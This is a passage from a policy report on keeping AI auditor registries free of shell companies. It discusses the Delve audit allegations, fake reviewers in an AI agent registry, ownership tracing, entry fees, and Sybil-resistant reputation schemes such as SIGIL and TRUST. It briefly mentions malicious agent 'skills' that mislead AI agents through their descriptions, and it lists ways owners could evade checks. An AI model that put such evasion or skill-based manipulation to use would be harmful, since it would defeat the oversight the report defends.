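DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went to one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, and that the two belong to one operation. Both claimed to have American offices, but DeepDelver says these were mailboxes, virtual offices, a private home and an unrelated accountant's office, and that the real work took place in India. When DeepDelver asked Gradient for a price, a director reportedly offered an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report together for less than $2,000. Gradient would issue the certificate and Accorp the report, and the same person would manage both.

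DeepDelver's more serious allegation is that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the client had described its own systems. One row of the spreadsheet contained mostly the letter "g", yet it had apparently produced a report with an auditor's statement. Another draft had a third firm's name on the cover but Accorp's licence number at the end of the opinion.

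The wording was also uniform. The same odd sentence about cloud infrastructure appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 drafts. All 259 drafts of the more demanding type, which covers several months, stated that the client had reported no security incidents, lost no customers and made no significant changes to key staff. The same word was missing from the statement about security incidents in all 259.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said in a blog post that Infinity Compliance quotes. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the posts relied on fabricated claims, selected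 screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

The template defence could explain some of the evidence, because compliance software often supplies standard descriptions of security controls. Repeated sentences in that part of a report are therefore weak evidence. Identical results are much harder to explain by templates. Even if each client had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about two in a million. The files were drafts, though, and an auditor could replace default text before signing. DeepDelver says the final reports it compared had the same text as the drafts, but it names only a couple of examples.

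Delve says it never signed a report, which is compatible with the main allegation that other firms signed reports Delve had written. If the allegation is true, checking the ownership of Delve and the auditors might have revealed nothing, since DeepDelver doesn't claim that Delve owned them. A regulator would have had to compare the reports or look at the drafts.

No regulator, court or professional body appears to have published a finding on the allegations. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's article from May 2026, described them as disputed and the situation as still developing. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, a move one of Delve's founders described as "parting ways", according to The Tech. This private decision doesn't establish what happened.

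The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has increased its scrutiny of SOC 2 work in general. Accounting firms in the United States review one another's work under a system called peer review. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* reports that the AICPA's peer review staff have been monitoring firms that issue SOC 2 reports, including those that issue large numbers with the help of outside software platforms. The Journal of Accountancy explains that, in some cases, an expert also examines the reviewer's work and checks whether the conclusion was right.

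A new firm's first peer review is normally due 18 months after it enrols, according to Lema AI, which sells software for checking suppliers. An owner of several firms could therefore avoid review by closing one after 17 months and continuing under a new name.

These problems will matter more for AI as accountants move into the field. In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Anyone relying on the certification will need to know whether the firm that signed the report also did the work.

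### Fake reviewers in an open registry

The best measurements of Sybil behaviour in an AI registry come from ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on public blockchains so that one company's agent can judge whether to trust another's. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. To find reviewers with a common controller, they identified the account that first sent money to each reviewer's account, then followed the funding chain back to its origin. They flagged reviewers whose funding chains began with the same account, but excluded chains that began with an automated contract, since such contracts often serve many unrelated people.

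| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged | Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no ratings after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left most rated agents with no reputation at all. Most rated agents on Ethereum kept theirs, because flagged reviewers had rated only about a quarter of them. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain.

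Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, because two strangers who bought currency from the same exchange might have received their first money from the same account. But the researchers also found that the largest groups behaved alike, moving through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores with the same labels. This looks more like automated rating than separate customers giving their opinions.

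Faking a reputation was also cheap. A rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum, and one more top rating was typically enough to lift an agent's average above 90 out of 100. Owners could get round the ban on rating their own agents by opening another account. Almost none of the ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent.

The study measured anonymous accounts that rate AI agents, not licensed auditors. Setting up an audit firm costs far more than opening an account and leaves records with a government office, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how many AI auditors are shells. The study still gives reason to be wary of rules that apply only to a named identity, because a ban on auditing one's own work does little if the owner can have a sister company do the audit.

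No Sybil attack on an official register of AI auditors appears to be on record. This is not very reassuring, because such registers barely exist yet, and an attack would be hard to recognise on one that doesn't record who owns the auditors.

### Signs of a common controller

Regulators and large buyers can look for several signs that auditors are connected. Most of these signs have innocent explanations, and some are easy to hide.

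| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How an owner could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Same registered address | Many companies use one registration agent | Rent another address |
| Same wording in reports | A standard template | Have a language model reword them |
| Same directors or experts | Experts are scarce and some work freelance | Appoint stand-ins |
| Same source of start-up money | One foundation supports several evaluators | Send the money through other people |
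| Same mistakes on test cases | Some faults are hard for everyone | Pay for genuinely separate examinations |

Shared wording helped DeepDelver make its case, but it will probably become less useful as evidence. A language model can rewrite one report in 500 different styles for almost nothing. Repeated conclusions are harder to disguise, because changing them changes what the report claims about the client. Investigators can also ask for a document's editing history, which may reveal who wrote the conclusions and when.

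Funding is often better evidence of common control than names and addresses. For companies, a simple equivalent of the method used on the blockchains is to find out who paid to set up the auditor, who covers its rent and insurance, and who lends it money. Coefficient Giving supports both Redwood Research and Epoch AI, for example, but that doesn't mean it directs their findings. Control depends on whether the funder can appoint managers, choose clients or change reports.

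Registration records can also make separate owners look like one. Xiong and colleagues found that one account on Base had received 6,975 agent identities but had passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, so it was probably handing out identities for a platform. A law firm that sets up companies for many clients could create the same false impression on a register of auditors.

A regulator can also test auditors directly by giving them the same cases with known faults. Consider two auditors that each miss 20% of faults. On 50 faulty cases, they should both miss about two if their mistakes are unrelated, about five at the correlation Kohli measured, and ten if one party does the work for both. If the regulator investigates whenever both auditors miss the same five or more cases, it will

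- wrongly suspect about 5% of unrelated pairs
- catch about 59% of pairs with Kohli's correlation
- catch about 98% of pairs for which one party does all the work.

This test is practical for hiring software, where a regulator could prepare 50 sets of data with known biases, but not for audits of frontier developers, which take months and involve only a handful of companies. It also detects shared mistakes rather than shared ownership, so an owner with two competent teams could pass it and still order both to approve a favoured client.

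Regulators of frontier auditors will therefore have to rely mainly on records of ownership, money, staff and drafts. A buyer can seek some of the same information by asking each auditor to state in writing who controls it, who drafted its conclusions, and which AI models and outside experts it used. If two auditors give the same name in any answer, the buyer should find out how much of the work that party did before counting their reports as two opinions.

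## Admitting auditors so that shell bodies gain nothing

An agency that assigns auditors by lottery gives owners of audit bodies a reason to register shell companies. If one owner adds ten shells to a list of ten honest bodies, that owner wins half the draws on average. If an important system needs two different auditors, the owner has a 24% chance of controlling both.

The remedy is to give each ownership group one entry, however many companies it has, so that registering another shell doesn't improve its odds. The owner then wins one draw in eleven and can never supply both auditors for the same system.

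One entry per owner wastes capacity if a large group has several real teams. The agency could instead give each group entries in proportion to its qualified staff, counting every person once. Dividing twenty people among ten companies would not add entries, so shells gain nothing under this rule either. But a firm that employed half the country's experts would win half the draws, so the agency would also have to cap each group's share.

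The United States made a similar change to its lottery for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. Each employer's registration used to count as a separate entry, so a worker registered by five employers had five chances. The government now draws workers instead of registrations. Eligible registrations fell from 758,994 to 470,342 in the first year of the new system and to 343,981 in the second, according to Faegre Drinker's *H-1B Cap Reached for Fiscal Year 2026 and Potential Process Changes Ahead*. In the second year, only 7,828 registrations were for workers who had more than one.

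National Law Review's *USCIS Data Shows Drop in H-1B Registrations This Year* reports that the immigration agency also credited its fraud investigations. But the number of different workers hardly changed in the first year, so most of that year's fall in registrations came from fewer duplicates. A rise in the registration fee from $10 to $215 may explain part of the second fall.

The new H-1B lottery relies on passports to identify workers. *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (Federal Register, 2024) discusses the passport requirement separately from a bar on multiple registrations by related companies. Companies have no equivalent document showing who controls them, so a regulator of auditors has to find out for itself who controls each one.

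### Tracing owners

The agency should start by confirming the applicant's legal identity and tracing its ownership to the people at the top, which catches ordinary shell companies.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already does something similar for the private laboratories and certification bodies that check phones and other radio equipment. It aims to exclude bodies controlled by foreign adversaries, but it needs much the same information. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) requires each body to report everyone who holds 5% or more of its shares or votes, and to update the report within 30 days of a change. A body loses its recognition if it gives false information or if a prohibited party holds 10% or more of it. The rule also covers the organisations that accredit laboratories, because prohibited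 owners could otherwise take control of those instead.

A fixed threshold is quick to apply but blunt. In November 2026, the FCC withdrew recognition from a laboratory in Shenzhen because a Chinese state-owned company owned 15% of it. The other 85% belonged to a subsidiary of the Swiss testing company SGS, which appointed seven of the ten directors (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*).

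That strictness may suit national security, but it works less well for counting auditors. The same few index-fund managers own more than 5% of most large American companies, so a low threshold could count rival consulting firms as one group. If the same investor holds 10% of two auditors, that should therefore prompt an inquiry, and the two should count as one unless they can show that the investor controls neither.

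An owner can evade these checks by putting shares in the names of friends, with each holding below the reporting threshold. Standard company codes would help only a little, because they would stop one company from appearing under two spellings, but each shell company could still obtain its own code. The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that the FCC is considering whether to require these codes and how to treat common ownership of certification bodies and laboratories.

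### Tracing money and managers

A party can control an auditor without owning any of it, so the FCC also looks at who can set a body's budget, appoint its senior staff, or end its important contracts, even if nobody has used that power. It also treats a body as controlled if a prohibited party finances most of its activities.

That last test would be too strict for AI auditors, because it would count nonprofits as one body merely for sharing a main donor. The agency should require them to disclose the shared funder, but count them as one only if the funder has some power over their work.

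Comparing the directors and funders of all applicants will expose careless owners of shell bodies, but others can fund a shell covertly by buying training courses from it that nobody attends. A secret agreement about which clients will pass their audits leaves even less evidence, so the agency will sometimes depend on an employee to report it.

Accreditation bodies are poorly placed to investigate ownership. Some told the FCC that their technical experts couldn't do it. The FCC then made each laboratory certify who owns it, while holding accreditors responsible for what they knew or should have known. An AI regulator could likewise let accreditors assess auditors' competence while checking ownership itself.

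### Testing competence

A competence test catches shells that have no qualified staff, but it is hard to design because the field hasn't settled what an AI auditor does. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that over half of the documents it reviewed didn't specify the auditor's role. In American aviation certification, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a specific quality standard. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for *Going pro?*. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how to apply these requirements and how much of each an auditor needs.

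An owner of several shell bodies can get them all through the admission tests by lending each one the same experts. To prevent this, the agency should register each expert under only one firm and test all the firms at the same time. It should hold the tests in person, because unqualified applicants can now use an AI model to answer many written questions. A rich owner can still hire a separate team for each shell.

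### Inspecting real audits

A firm with qualified staff may still sign reports that somebody else wrote. The agency can check for this by choosing several finished audits itself, reading the notes and drafts, and questioning the people who signed. A new firm has no finished audits, so an inspector would have to watch its first audit.

A case from radio testing shows why paperwork isn't enough. SLG-CPC, an FCC-recognised laboratory in China, admitted submitting many reports with data copied from other reports. The FCC found 33 product registrations that apparently relied on identical test reports, even for entirely different products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026).

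The regulator also has to define which tasks the named auditor must do itself. In October 2026, the FCC barred recognised bodies from keeping a headquarters in an approved country while doing the work elsewhere. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026) lists what counts as a laboratory's work, including measurement, technical analysis, and preparing or approving the report. An earlier FCC order requires bodies to disclose how many people do the testing and certification, and where. An AI regulator could similarly require the named auditor to choose the tests, analyse the results and write the conclusions, while allowing subcontractors to supply specialist evidence.

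Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor might be a "front" for a subcontractor that does all the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. A signature makes someone answerable but doesn't prove that they did the work. A dishonest firm could use a language model to invent convincing notes afterwards, so the agency should also visit some audits while they are under way.

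### Requiring capital and repeating the checks

A capital or insurance requirement screens out companies with no assets, which an owner can abandon after a bad audit without losing much. An owner with several shells may try to meet the requirement by moving one deposit between them before each inspection, or by buying a single policy that names them all. The agency should therefore require each body to hold its own capital at all times, and confirm with the insurer that each body has a separate coverage limit.

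All of these checks can go out of date. An owner who fails to get a shell admitted can buy an honest auditor already on the list. Reporting ownership changes within 30 days helps, but the agency also has to repeat the inspections.

*Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), a study of computer networks, explains why repeated checks alone may add little work for an attacker, who can reuse work from an earlier check or do one piece of work for many identities. To prevent this, each identity must do its own fresh work for every check, all identities must meet the same deadline, and the work must consist of steps that nobody can combine or skip. In the researchers' tests, these requirements limited each processor core to one active identity per period, compared with about 80,000 when each identity only had to send a signed message.

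The agency could meet these conditions for auditors by inspecting every audit body in the same week, choosing the audit file on the morning of each inspection, and questioning the staff registered to that body. This might be practical once a year, but probably not once a month.

### Why proof of a unique person isn't enough

Digital identity systems are sometimes suggested as a defence against Sybil attacks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an AI agent. The credential could show only that a real person is responsible for the agent, without revealing their name.

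Proof of personhood is stricter because it aims to give each human being exactly one credential. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) examines several methods, including "pseudonym parties", where people gather in different places at the same time and each receives one anonymous token. A person can't collect two tokens because they can't attend two gatherings at once.

Ten such credentials would prove that ten auditing firms have ten different directors, but one owner could still employ all ten and decide what they report. The firms' independence depends on who pays and instructs their directors, which the credentials don't show. The credentials could help the agency stop one expert from appearing on five staff lists, but if it can ask for passports, it can do that without them.

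### When an entry fee deters shells

A regulator that can't trace every owner might try to make shells unprofitable. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives a simple model. If a prize *R* goes to one entry at random, other people hold *y* entries, and each entry costs *c*, then someone with *x* entries can expect to gain

*R* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*

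With a prize of 10, three rival entries and a cost of 0.1 per entry, one entry brings an expected gain of 2.4 and two bring 3.8. The second entry raises the expected prize by 1.5, so the cost per entry would have to be 15 times as high to deter it.

The same formula applies to a lottery of auditors. Suppose that there are ten honest bodies and that an owner whose bodies won every draw would make $10 million a year from developers that secretly pay for lenient certificates. The cost in the table is the yearly cost of keeping one body on the list, including any fee.

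| Yearly cost per body | Most profitable number of bodies | Share of draws | Owner's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90 | 90% | $8.1 million |
| $100,000 | 22 | 69% | $4.7 million |
| $300,000 | 8 | 44% | $2.0 million |
| $500,000 | 4 | 29% | $0.9 million |
| $800,000 | 1 | 9% | $0.1 million |

A second body loses money only if the cost exceeds about $760,000 a year. A one-time fee would have to be much higher to have the same effect, because the owner can spread it over many years.

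Honest auditors would have to pay the fee as well. If each does one $2 million audit a year and keeps a quarter of that after costs, it earns $500,000. A $760,000 fee, high enough to deter the second shell, would drive them all out of business.

Small fees look more promising in research on online communities. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) studied communities whose members pay one another for favours in an artificial currency. If identities are free, a member's best strategy is to create as many as possible. But a member who already gets most of the available work gains little from another identity, so a modest cost is often enough to discourage creating more. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, however, argues that a cost low enough for most people is a minor business expense for a rich attacker, while one high enough to deter even casual attackers excludes people who can't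 afford it. AI auditing is closer to this second case, since a single lenient certificate can be worth millions to a developer.

A penalty for hiding an owner works better than a fee because honest auditors don't pay it. Suppose the yearly fee is $20,000, the agency has a 25% chance each year of discovering a hidden shell, and the penalty is $3 million. A shell then has an expected cost of $770,000 a year, enough to make it unprofitable, while an honest auditor still pays $20,000. The owner has to be personally liable for the penalty, since a shell company may have no money. The calculation also depends on the agency finding one in four hidden shells each year.

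### Who gets shut out

Capital, insurance and track-record rules have purposes besides deterring shell bodies. An auditor with no assets can't compensate people harmed by a negligent report. It may also be unable to protect a developer's secrets from hackers. A firm with many past clients gives the agency more evidence to judge it by, and a large firm can more easily afford to lose a client.

But these rules can increase an owner's influence if the owner is rich. Take the list with ten honest bodies and ten shells, and suppose a new rule requires each body to hold $2 million. If six of the honest bodies can't raise the money and the owner funds all its shells, its share of the draws rises from 50% to 71%. The owner keeps the capital, so at an interest rate of 5% the requirement costs it only $100,000 a year per shell.

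Universities and nonprofits are likely to be among those excluded, which would be a serious loss in a field with so few experts. Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers as a large pool of potential auditors, and warn that the field may otherwise struggle to find enough people without ties to the industry. They also note that auditors usually have far less capital than developers or insurers. Auditors who could be bankrupted by a lawsuit may refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most useful.

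A market with only a few approved firms is also easier to capture. Those firms may sell consulting to the developers they audit, and a regulator will hesitate to remove one when nobody can take over its work. The FCC's experience suggests that excluding laboratories can quickly reduce testing capacity. By April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost or failed to get recognition under its ownership rules. In a draft order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), the FCC acknowledged that its recent removals had "reduced the supply of testing". When it later decided to exclude laboratories in countries such as China, it gave manufacturers until December 2028 to find others.

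The best compromise is probably to be strict about owners and flexible about size. The agency could charge a low fee, set insurance requirements by the risk of each audit, and let a new body start with small, supervised jobs. It could judge track record by the team's past work, so that experienced researchers can set up a new firm. If it waives fees for nonprofits, it should grant only one waiver per owner, or owners will register their shells as nonprofits.

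### What current proposals leave out

The table covers four proposals for professionalising AI auditing: *Going pro?* from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

| Proposal | How auditors would qualify | Help for small or new auditors | Entry rule for related firms |
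|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Basic credentials plus endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity; accreditation for organisations | Limited roles for unaccredited people; training for academics | None |
| Groves and colleagues | Certificates for individuals, in separate tracks | Training and skills programmes | None |
| Partnership on AI | Vetting, regular competence checks and public member lists | Funding for nonprofits; compulsory insurance only if the market can supply it | None |
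| Fathom | Accreditation for both organisations and individuals | Specialist insurance and clearer liability | None |

None of the four recommends that auditors name their ultimate owners as a condition of entry. Brundage and colleagues come closest by recommending public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Those registers might reveal that some auditors share an owner, but their main purpose is to expose auditors' ties to the companies they audit.

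The proposals are better at excluding incompetent auditors than dependent ones. A certificate for individuals can show that someone knows how to test a model, but ten certified experts may all work for the same owner. Groves and colleagues say that certification is "not a silver bullet", and their interviewees disagreed about who should provide it. Partnership on AI's vetting and disciplinary procedures could include ownership checks, though its recommendations don't mention them.

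Fathom makes a good case for accreditation. It quotes Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, saying that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". It also warns that the largest incumbents may end up defining the field. But its rules on independence, like those in the other proposals, cover an auditor's relationship with its clients but not with other auditors.

An ownership rule would not require a new institution. The agency that designates IVOs under California's SB 813 could ask for owners' names in its criteria. Under the FRONTIER Act, the planned rules on disclosing funding could require applicants to list every other auditor with the same owner, main funder or managers.

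## Weighting auditors by their track record

Once a regulator knows who controls each auditor, it can use reputation scores, which are numbers based on an auditor's past work, to decide how much the auditor's opinions count or what work it may do. For example, the scores could be used to decide which audit firms get the hardest audits or how often somebody re-checks them. The value of the scores depends first on who assigns them.

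### Whose opinion forms the reputation

King expects track records to keep IVOs up to standard, backed by the Commerce Department's power to revoke licences for biased or shoddy work. But a record based on developers' opinions could reward IVOs for leniency instead of accuracy.

The earlier example of 1,000 systems shows how misleading such a record could be. The honest auditor passed 800 systems and the captured one passed 940. If every client gives a good rating after a pass and a bad one after a failure, the honest auditor scores 80% and the captured auditor 94%. If they are scored on correct verdicts instead, the honest auditor gets 92% and the captured one 78%.

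Developers know useful things about auditors, such as whether they kept secrets and understood the system. A regulator could publish those opinions separately from its accuracy scores. King's argument is stronger where buyers or insurers accept certificates only from accurate auditors, since developers then have a reason to hire accurate auditors. But buyers need accuracy scores to identify them, and the Commerce Department needs a way to discover shoddy work.

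### Why newcomers have to earn trust

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies reputation on the internet, where people can easily change their names. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If both cheat, they earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

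If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if names are free, a cheat can take a new one and pass for a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence by anyone, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust convention is for newcomers to accept poor treatment until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that if players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, which is unavoidable when names are free.

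New auditors could be limited to small, supervised jobs for their first few years. The income they lose in that time has to exceed what an auditor could make by selling a dishonest certificate. If a new auditor earns $300,000 a year less than an established one for three years, an established auditor that ruins its reputation and starts again under a new name loses $900,000. That would deter it from selling a false certificate for $500,000, but not for $5 million.

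Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which shut out people who gain little from taking part. Another option they considered was giving each person a single permanent identifier in each community. Checking who owns an auditor before admitting it serves the same purpose as the identifier. Some hidden owners will get past those checks, so new auditors still need a probation period.

### Which reputation rules resist Sybil attacks

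New auditors have no results to show, so a scheme may let established auditors vouch for them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, examined when an attacker can exploit such a system with false identities. According to a summary by the computer scientist Traupman, they found that every symmetric scoring rule is vulnerable. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, not on who gives or receives them.

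An attacker can beat a symmetric rule by copying the whole network, with a false identity in place of each real participant and the same endorsements between them. The rule can't distinguish the false network from the real one, so the false copy of the most trusted auditor gets the same score as the real auditor.

To avoid this, the calculation has to start from someone already known to be trustworthy. According to Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric rules are Sybil-proof. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes appeared to prove that any rule with three particular properties must allow very profitable Sybil attacks, but Stannat and colleagues found that this result doesn't hold under stricter definitions of what the attacker gains.

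EigenTrust, an algorithm published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from a small group that the designers trust. Each participant divides its trust among others it has had good experiences with, and endorsements from highly trusted participants count for more. The scores *t* satisfy

*t* = (1 − *a*) × *C*ᵀ*t* + *a* × *p*

Here *C* records how each participant divides its trust, *p* is the trust assigned to the starting group, and *a* is the share of trust that returns to that group each round.

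EigenTrust limits but does not eliminate what an attacker can gain from false identities. Suppose *a* is 15% and honest auditors give 1% of their trust to an attacker. With one identity that endorses nobody, the attacker gets about 0.8% of all trust. With two identities that endorse only each other, it gets 5.4%, because the trust they receive keeps circulating between them. Adding another thousand identities does not increase this share.

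Flow-based systems set a firmer limit by giving each endorsement a maximum capacity and letting trust flow to an auditor only through a chain of endorsements. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses this method to decide which payments AI agents may make to one another. In its example network, honest agents extend two endorsements of 10 units each to an attacker. The table adapts this example to auditors.

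| Who vouches | For whom | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Auditor A | 30 |
| Regulator | Auditor C | 30 |
| Auditor A | Auditor B | 10 |
| Auditor C | Auditor B | 10 |
| Auditor B | Each of its four shells | 1,000 |

If each unit allows $1 million of audit work, B and its shells can do at most $20 million between them, because all their trust has to come through A and C. The cap stays at $20 million even if B creates 10,000 shells and endorses each of them without limit.

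But the regulator has to keep track of the work already assigned. If it calculated each shell's limit separately, each of the four would qualify for $20 million, or $80 million in total. AgentValve avoids this by reserving capacity along the chain for every payment. Good feedback releases the capacity, while bad feedback uses it up permanently, so anyone who vouches for a cheat loses some of their power to vouch. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

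*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off in reputation systems between generality, resistance to Sybil attacks and operation without a trusted party. Designers of open networks want to avoid a trusted party, but a scheme for AI auditors can use its regulator as the trusted starting point.

### How SIGIL weights its auditors

In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) present SIGIL, which weights auditors' votes by reputation when vetting "skills", packages of instructions and tools that people add to AI agents. They designed it because a malicious skill can mislead an agent through its description alone, before any code runs. At least five auditors examine each skill, using whatever methods they like, and vote "safe", vote "unsafe" or abstain. SIGIL approves the skill if "safe" gets at least 60% of the weight of the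 votes cast.

An auditor's weight equals its reputation score, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and starts at 100. If an approved skill gets through a monitoring period without incident, every auditor that voted for it gains 15 points. If someone later proves that the skill was malicious, those auditors lose 30. Scores also shrink by about 0.5% per period, so auditors can't rely forever on old work. Auditors must put up a deposit, but a larger deposit doesn't give them more weight. If it did, a rich attacker could outvote auditors with better records.

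Suppose three attackers and two well-established honest auditors vote on a malicious skill. If the attackers are new, their combined 300 points give them 13% of the weight, and the skill fails. If all five auditors have 1,000 points each, the attackers have exactly 60% of the weight, and the skill passes.

SIGIL claims to tolerate up to 40% malicious auditors, but it is much better at stopping new attackers than those who first build a good reputation. In a simulation of 20 auditors over 100 votes, accuracy improved even with 40% malicious auditors, as the attackers lost reputation. Another simulation tested new attackers against established auditors. A malicious skill was approved 0.18% of the time when 30% of auditors were malicious, and 0.84% of the time when 40% were. If the attackers had reputations as good as everyone else's, any three of the five auditors reviewing a skill could approve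 it, and the chances would rise to about 16% and 32%.

SIGIL also takes a fixed amount, twice the standard reward, from an auditor's deposit as soon as it votes against the committee's verdict, which is known as slashing. The reward for agreeing depends on reputation, so a newcomer gets only a tenth of the standard amount. To break even, a newcomer has to agree with the verdict more than 95% of the time, compared with 67% for an auditor with a full reputation.

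These costs are high for a newcomer. In a 600-round simulation by Shen and colleagues, consistently honest auditors nearly doubled their money, but the simulation paid everyone at the full rate from the start, so it doesn't show that honest newcomers could afford to stay.

The researchers built the software and ran its registry on four databases and blockchains, but they only simulated the auditors' reputations and losses. Their headline accuracy of 97.6% comes from an equal vote of six scanning methods on 1,079 real skills, without reputation weights. The best single scanner reached 96.0%. The researchers acknowledge that scanners helped them select and label the test skills, which may have inflated the results.

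### Why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of auditors that checks an AI model's reasoning step by step. Computer programs check calculations, language models check ordinary reasoning, and human experts judge the hardest steps. Auditors commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's. Their voting weight depends on deposits, and a step passes with about two-thirds of the total weight.

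TRUST counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus. In the paper's numerical example, a correct vote earns 6 units, while an auditor with the lowest reputation has a 50% chance of losing 8 units for an incorrect one. If such an auditor is a biologist who notices a danger that her four colleagues have missed, she loses an average of 4 units by reporting it and gains 6 by voting with them. She can't see their votes, but she can often guess them, so she does best financially by reporting what she expects them to say.

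The rule works reasonably well if most auditors can recognise the truth and their mistakes are unrelated, which TRUST's main proof assumes. It does the most damage when auditors share a blind spot, as the AI models in Kohli's tests did, because a dissenter is then especially valuable.

SIGIL also penalises dissenters at first, but if a second audit reverses the verdict, they share 40% of the money taken from the auditors that approved the skill. If four auditors approved it and one dissented, the dissenter loses two standard rewards and later receives 3.2. If three approved it and two dissented, each dissenter receives only 1.2 and ends up 0.8 worse off, though its reputation improves. Dissenters get nothing unless somebody finds enough evidence to trigger the second audit.

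A regulator could avoid the problem by not penalising auditors for disagreeing until a re-check shows who was right. It could also pay a bonus for a dissent that proves correct, to give auditors a reason to look for unusual dangers.

Huang and colleagues say TRUST gives correct results with up to 30% hostile participants, and they report tests with 20%. At least one of their supporting calculations is wrong. They put the chance of at least four correct votes at about 85% for a panel of five human experts with a 30% rate of honest mistakes and 10% hostile members, but their own formula gives 39%. They tested TRUST on standard sets of questions and with 30 human participants, but they calculated auditors' profits and losses from formulas instead of observing people with money at stake.

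### When a deposit deters bribery

An auditor with a new name and no deposit has little to lose, so a small bribe may buy a very valuable certificate. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how AI agents trade with one another, calculate the deposit needed to prevent this. If an attacker gains *g* from a false certificate, needs *t* auditors to approve it, and each false approval has a probability *q* of costing the auditor its deposit *b*, then bribery doesn't pay when

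*b* > *g* ÷ (*t* × *q*)

Suppose a false certificate is worth $2 million. With one auditor and a 5% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit has to exceed $40 million. Requiring three approvals lowers the minimum to about $13 million per auditor. If the chance of losing the deposit also rises to 50%, about $1.3 million each is enough.

The formula works only if someone can prove misconduct. Sun and colleagues warn that such proof may not exist for subjective tasks, and much of a frontier audit is judgement. A regulator that slashed deposits over reasonable disagreements would drive away careful auditors, but the deposits would not deter misconduct if it never slashed them.

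Deposits can also decide how much an auditor's vote counts, as in TRUST. Unlike equal voting, this gives an owner no extra weight for dividing a fixed deposit among ten shell auditors. But a richer owner can buy more influence. For AI auditors, it makes more sense to use deposits only to pay penalties.

### Rare failures make outcome-based scores useless

The most obvious way to score auditors is to count how many of the systems they certified later caused serious harm, but this can take decades. If an auditor issues ten certificates a year and one certified system in 200 causes serious harm, the first such case will take 20 years on average.

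The table compares this auditor with one whose certified systems fail four times as often.

| Years in business | Certificates | Good auditor has no failures yet | Bad auditor has no failures yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 50 | 78% | 36% |
| 10 | 100 | 61% | 13% |
| 20 | 200 | 37% | 2% |

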